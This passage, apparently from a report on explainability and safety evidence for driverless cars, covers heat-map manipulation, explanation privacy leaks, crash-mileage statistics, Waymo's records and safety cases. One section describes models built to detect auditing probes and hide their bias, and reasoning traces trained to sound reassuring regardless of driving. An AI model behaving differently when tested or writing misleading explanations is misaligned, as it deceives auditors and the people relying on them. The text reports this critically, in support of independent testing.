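Heat maps can be manipulated because a network's output can stay almost the same while its gradient changes a lot. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(10,000x) to a brake score changes the score by at most 0.001 but can change its gradient by as much as 10. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), Dombrowski and colleagues showed that tiny changes to an image could make a heat map resemble a picture of their choice while the network's output stayed nearly constant. They also found that smoothing the network's response made such manipulation harder.

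A company could also design a model to mislead its auditors. SHAP and a similar method, LIME, test a model on artificial variations of an input. Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that a biased model could detect these artificial inputs and give unbiased outputs for them, so that the explanations did not reveal its bias.

A driving VLA's reasoning trace may be even easier to manipulate. If the path barely depends on the text, as the tests of Alpamayo 1.5 suggest, a developer could train the model to write more reassuring text with little effect on its driving. A regulator or court should therefore not accept an explanation just because the manufacturer's tool produced it. An independent expert with a sealed copy of the model could choose realistic changes to the scene and measure how each one affects the path. Training could change the results of that test only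 if the model learned to recognise the test scenes or to drive differently in general.

### What an explanation can give away

Explanations can reveal information that a company or patient wants to keep private. For a linear model with *n* inputs and no constant term, someone who sees only the outputs generally needs *n* well-chosen queries to work out all the weights, but a single gradient heat map reveals them all. A deep network is harder to reconstruct, but gradients still help someone copy it, and an attacker can use the copy to prepare attacks on the original.

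Explanations can also leak training data. Shokri, Strobel and Zick found in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2021) that some gradient-based explanations help an attacker infer whether a particular record was in the training set. If the model was trained on one hospital's patients, this could reveal that someone was treated there. Explanations that display influential training examples can expose the records themselves.

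The risk depends on how much detail an explanation gives and who can request it. A public service that returned exact gradients for any image would reveal far more than a passenger display that reads "approaching stopped vehicle". Manufacturers can limit the risk by giving detailed explanations only to engineers and investigators and recording who requests them.

### Whether explanations support secure design

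The evidence for using explanations to find faults is fairly good when engineers follow up the explanations with experiments. DeGrave and colleagues confirmed a shortcut that heat maps had suggested, and Cercola and colleagues used a diagnosis to make a repair that prevented collisions in simulation. CW-Net's display helped Motional's team resolve a fault on a real car. Sparse autoencoders are less proven, since neither driving study shows that naming features leads to safer driving.

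The case for using explanations is weaker for resisting attacks than for finding faults. Explanations can support a detector such as SentiNet, but an attacker who knows the method may be able to evade it, and each detailed explanation an outsider obtains may make an attack easier. A manufacturer that wants to claim better security should therefore measure how often attacks succeed with and without the explanation tool, including attacks by testers who know exactly how it works.

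## Showing safety by testing instead of explanation

A manufacturer can also measure the safety of its cars directly, by counting crashes. Some philosophers and medical researchers argue that if an AI system's results are good enough, nobody needs to know how it reached its decisions.

### The case for relying on results

The argument is best developed in medicine. The review *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* traces one version of it to the philosopher Alex London, who argued in 2019 that demanding explanations from AI applies a double standard. According to *“Just” accuracy?*, London holds that physicians can't always explain how a treatment works, and that accuracy supported by empirical evidence matters most.

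Many examples from the history of medicine support his view. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure how lithium stabilises mood. Treatments based on plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons treating breast cancer used to remove as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well.

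Maya Krishnan's paper *Against Interpretability*, which Pedeferri (2021) examines in an article of the same name, argues that the term "interpretability" has no precise meaning and that interpretability is usually a means to some other end. People who ask for it may want to know, for instance, that a system doesn't discriminate. Engineers can test directly whether a car detects dark-skinned pedestrians as reliably as light-skinned ones, without interpreting the detector. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam likewise argued in 2021 that rigorous validation of medical AI is a more direct safeguard than current methods of explaining individual decisions.

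Explanations can also do harm. *To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental evidence that they may make wrong predictions harder to recognise. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports that, according to Babic and colleagues, post-hoc explanations give people "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the model better.

The pneumonia model that predicted a low risk of death for asthma patients is a hard case for both sides. Defenders of testing can rightly say that the model was accurate at its intended task, predicting deaths under existing care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needs urgent treatment without testing it for that purpose. But a trial of the model in that role might have exposed the problem only after asthma patients had gone without treatment. Researchers found the problem by inspecting the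 model, before it harmed anyone.

Specialists still disagree about whether explainability is necessary. Of the 44 papers in the review that discusses London, 27 held that it was not an ethical requirement, at least in some contexts, and 17 held that it was. Another review, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, covered 34 publications and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time.

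Grote frames the dispute more usefully in *The Allure of Simplicity*, arguing that a medical model's opacity is a problem insofar as it may keep the model from working in new settings or keep clinicians from making good decisions with it. A driverless taxi normally has no human sharing its decisions, so the main remaining question is whether a good record on some roads, with some software, will carry over to other roads and software.

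### How many miles it takes

A company needs a long driving record to show much about how often its cars kill people, because deaths are rare per mile even when humans drive. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock from the research organisation RAND, used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Let *F* be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is then

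(1 − F)ⁿ

which has the same form as the chance of seeing no collision in repeated reruns of a crash. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet's death rate is no higher than *F*, the company needs enough death-free miles to bring this chance down to 5%. Solving for *n* gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F

With F = 1.09 / 100,000,000, the required distance is about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover it. A single death during testing would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

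Stronger claims require many more miles, as the table shows. All the figures are for 95% confidence.

| What the company wants to show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The fleet's rate is no higher than the human rate, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The fleet's rate, to within 20%, if it is about the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
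| The fleet's rate is lower, if it is really 20% lower (with an 80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe before release by test-driving alone. They also warned that the human death rate used as a benchmark changes over time. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the US rate for 2025 at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, close to the 2013 figure. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a lower rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026. To show that it matches that rate, a fleet would need to drive about 303 million miles without a death.

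### What the robotaxi records show

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets. The table gives approximate numbers, some of them calculated from the reductions in crashes that Waymo published.

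| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Injury crash involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crash involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

These counts include crashes that other drivers caused. Waymo adjusts the figures for human drivers to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since some areas are more dangerous than others.

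Waymo has an interest in the result, but other researchers can check much of its work. It uses crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA, publishes its data and has described its methods in peer-reviewed papers. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. This adjustment is debatable, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. The comparison is with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so Waymo's advantage over a careful, sober driver would be smaller.

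The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, published its own analysis in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent overall.

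This agrees well with Waymo's own finding on injuries, although IIHS also relied on Waymo for the mileage. IIHS couldn't calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their driverless mileage. The figures are therefore good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers on the streets they use, but they don't show that driverless cars in general are safer.

Waymo's safety figures show much less about deaths. Its 271 million miles can't be compared directly with the 275 million in the RAND calculation, because the calculation assumes that nobody has died, and Waymo's figures combine deaths with serious injuries. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would cause only about three deaths over that distance, so one death more or fewer would change the comparison a great deal. Waymo says that it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on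 deaths.

The national death rate is also the wrong benchmark for Waymo's cars. It covers freeways and rural roads, while Waymo's comparison covers only city streets. It also counts crashes differently. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide, the national statistics contain one crash in 200 miles. If one of the cars is Waymo's, Waymo's record contains one crash in 100 miles. Comparing the two rates would therefore make Waymo's cars look more dangerous than they are.

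Simulation provides some indirect evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the cars would avoid many of the mistakes that kill people now. But simulating human crashes can't reveal new kinds of mistake, such as when a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian because its software had misjudged where she was.

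### What a good record leaves out

Unlike aspirin, a self-driving car's software changes after it has been tested. Waymo's figures combine data from every version it has used. The company says that separating the versions would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that safety researchers commonly pool data this way. Pooling is reasonable for measuring Waymo's overall effect, but it makes the figures a poor guide to the latest release.

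Suppose a new release tripled Waymo's rate of serious crashes, from 3 to 9 per 271 million miles. We would expect 0.66 serious crashes in its first 20 million miles, and about half the time there would be none. Less serious crashes and near misses would give an earlier warning, as long as whatever caused the serious crashes also made those more common.

A record also contains few examples of rare situations. Waymo's five areas get little snow, and its published comparison leaves out freeways, although Waymo argues that its cars drive far enough to meet many challenging situations regularly, such as another driver running a red light. A crash count misses dangerous behaviour that doesn't hurt anyone. Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, and those violations would appear in the table only if they led to a crash.

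Overall injuries can fall while injuries to a particular group rise. Waymo publishes separate figures for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, which helps, but each of these groups includes people who may face different risks. In an invented example, human drivers would injure 93 pedestrians over some distance, one of them in a wheelchair, while a robotaxi fleet injures 7 over the same distance, all of them in wheelchairs. The company could truthfully advertise a 92% reduction although its cars were seven times as dangerous to wheelchair users. More detailed statistics would reveal this without any explanation of the model, but only if someone thought to collect them.

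Fairness can require more than good results for every group. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that hospitals using AI to allocate scarce medical resources owe patients a fair procedure, and that a fair procedure requires explainability. The argument is stronger for a patient who is refused an intensive-care bed than for a pedestrian, who mainly needs the car not to hit her, though she may also want to know why if it does.

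Finally, an engineer can't tell from a crash rate what to repair. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. Engineers can see from the smaller improvement where to look, but they need the logs, and perhaps an explanation of the planner, to find out whether the Waymo cars were braking unexpectedly or other drivers were following too closely.

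A performance record is still just as important, but these objections show that it can't by itself justify putting a new version on the road. Waymo agrees and says it uses a separate review before deployment to decide whether a release is safe enough.

### How a safety case combines the evidence

Companies can combine crash records with other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They start with a broad claim, such as "this car is safe enough to carry passengers in Las Vegas", and divide it into narrower claims until they can support each one with evidence. They also have to explain why the evidence supports the claim. For example, a thousand successful tests in daylight are not good evidence for a claim about driving at night.

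UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is built around this method. It lists issues that a developer's safety case must address and requires an independent assessment, but it doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe particular tests. It also calls for developers to monitor the cars in use for measurements that could prove a claim wrong. If a company claimed that its cars always stop for school buses, a single recorded violation would show that the claim, and perhaps the argument behind it, needed revision.

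ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2024, gives guidance on the parts of a car that use AI. It builds on two older standards, ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions such as a failed sensor, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation. Neural networks often fail in this second way. ISO/PAS 8800 covers how developers select data, train and test a model, monitor it after release, and use the results to argue that the AI is safe.

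Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA)* (2026) shows how one developer uses a safety case. Motional, whose engineers helped create CW-Net, draws on UL 4600, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Its main claim is that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk. Three other claims support this: that the company manages safety responsibly, that the car can cope with component failures and attacks, and that it drives at least as well as a competent human.

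Evidence for the driving claim comes from simulation, closed tracks and public roads. Motional puts each major software release through the equivalent of 15 years of simulated driving. It also replays recorded road events to see how new software would respond. Software changes, service area changes and findings from investigations all trigger a review of the safety case. A board of senior staff decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

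Motional also reports more than 2 million autonomous miles without an "at-fault incident". By RAND's calculation, this is too few miles to show that its cars injure no more people than human drivers do, let alone that they kill no more. The total includes miles driven with a safety driver, who could prevent a crash, and the claim leaves out incidents for which Motional was not at fault. The company therefore has to rely heavily on its other evidence, but the assessment describes this only in general terms, so outsiders can't judge how strong it is.

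### Where explanations enter the argument

Motional's account of its safety case doesn't list explanations of the model as evidence, but such explanations could still support some of the claims. The table shows where they would fit in a hypothetical safety case for a car that must brake for stopped vehicles and other hazards.

| Claim | Evidence from testing | Evidence from explanations |
|---|---|---|
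| The planner brakes for stopped vehicles in scenes like those tested | 1,000 varied scenes without a collision | None needed |
| It will also brake in unfamiliar scenes | Tests in new places and weather | Counterfactual tests of which cues it relies on |
| Emergency braking provides a second layer of protection | Tests of each layer with the other switched off | Signs that the planner has ignored a hazard |
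| Engineers have repaired a fault | Reruns of the original event and tests in new scenes | A diagnosis of the cause, confirmed by experiment |

Test results alone can support the first claim. If the planner passes all 1,000 scenes, the same rule of 3 / *n* gives 95% confidence that it fails in no more than 0.3% of such scenes. This limit doesn't apply to scenes of a different kind. If every stopped vehicle in the tests had its brake lights on, the planner might have learned to brake for red lights and could hit a broken-down car whose lights were off. Engineers could discover this by editing the test images to turn off only the brake lights. They would then know which scenes to add to the test and which claim to withdraw until the planner passed them.

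Motional's track test with the cyclist illustrates the claim about a second layer. CW-Net's display indicated that the planner was ignoring the cyclist, but emergency braking stopped the car every time. Anyone who recorded only whether the car hit the cyclist would have missed this problem.

Such a failure can undermine the arithmetic of a safety case. Suppose the planner fails to avoid a hazard once in 1,000 encounters and emergency braking fails once in 100. If the failures are independent, both layers fail together once in

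1,000 × 100 = 100,000

encounters. But if the planner ignores cyclists altogether, only emergency braking protects them, and the car will hit one in every 100 it should have avoided. The risk to cyclists is then 1,000 times what the safety case assumed. Engineers could also have found the fault by testing the planner with emergency braking switched off in simulation, or by checking the log for emergency stops. The explanation was valuable because it gave them a reason to look.

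A developer that cites an explanation in its safety case should include the results of counterfactual tests of the explanation's faithfulness. If the argument depends on safety drivers understanding a display, the developer should also include the results of tests with safety drivers. An explanation that hasn't passed such tests shouldn't count as evidence that the car is safe.
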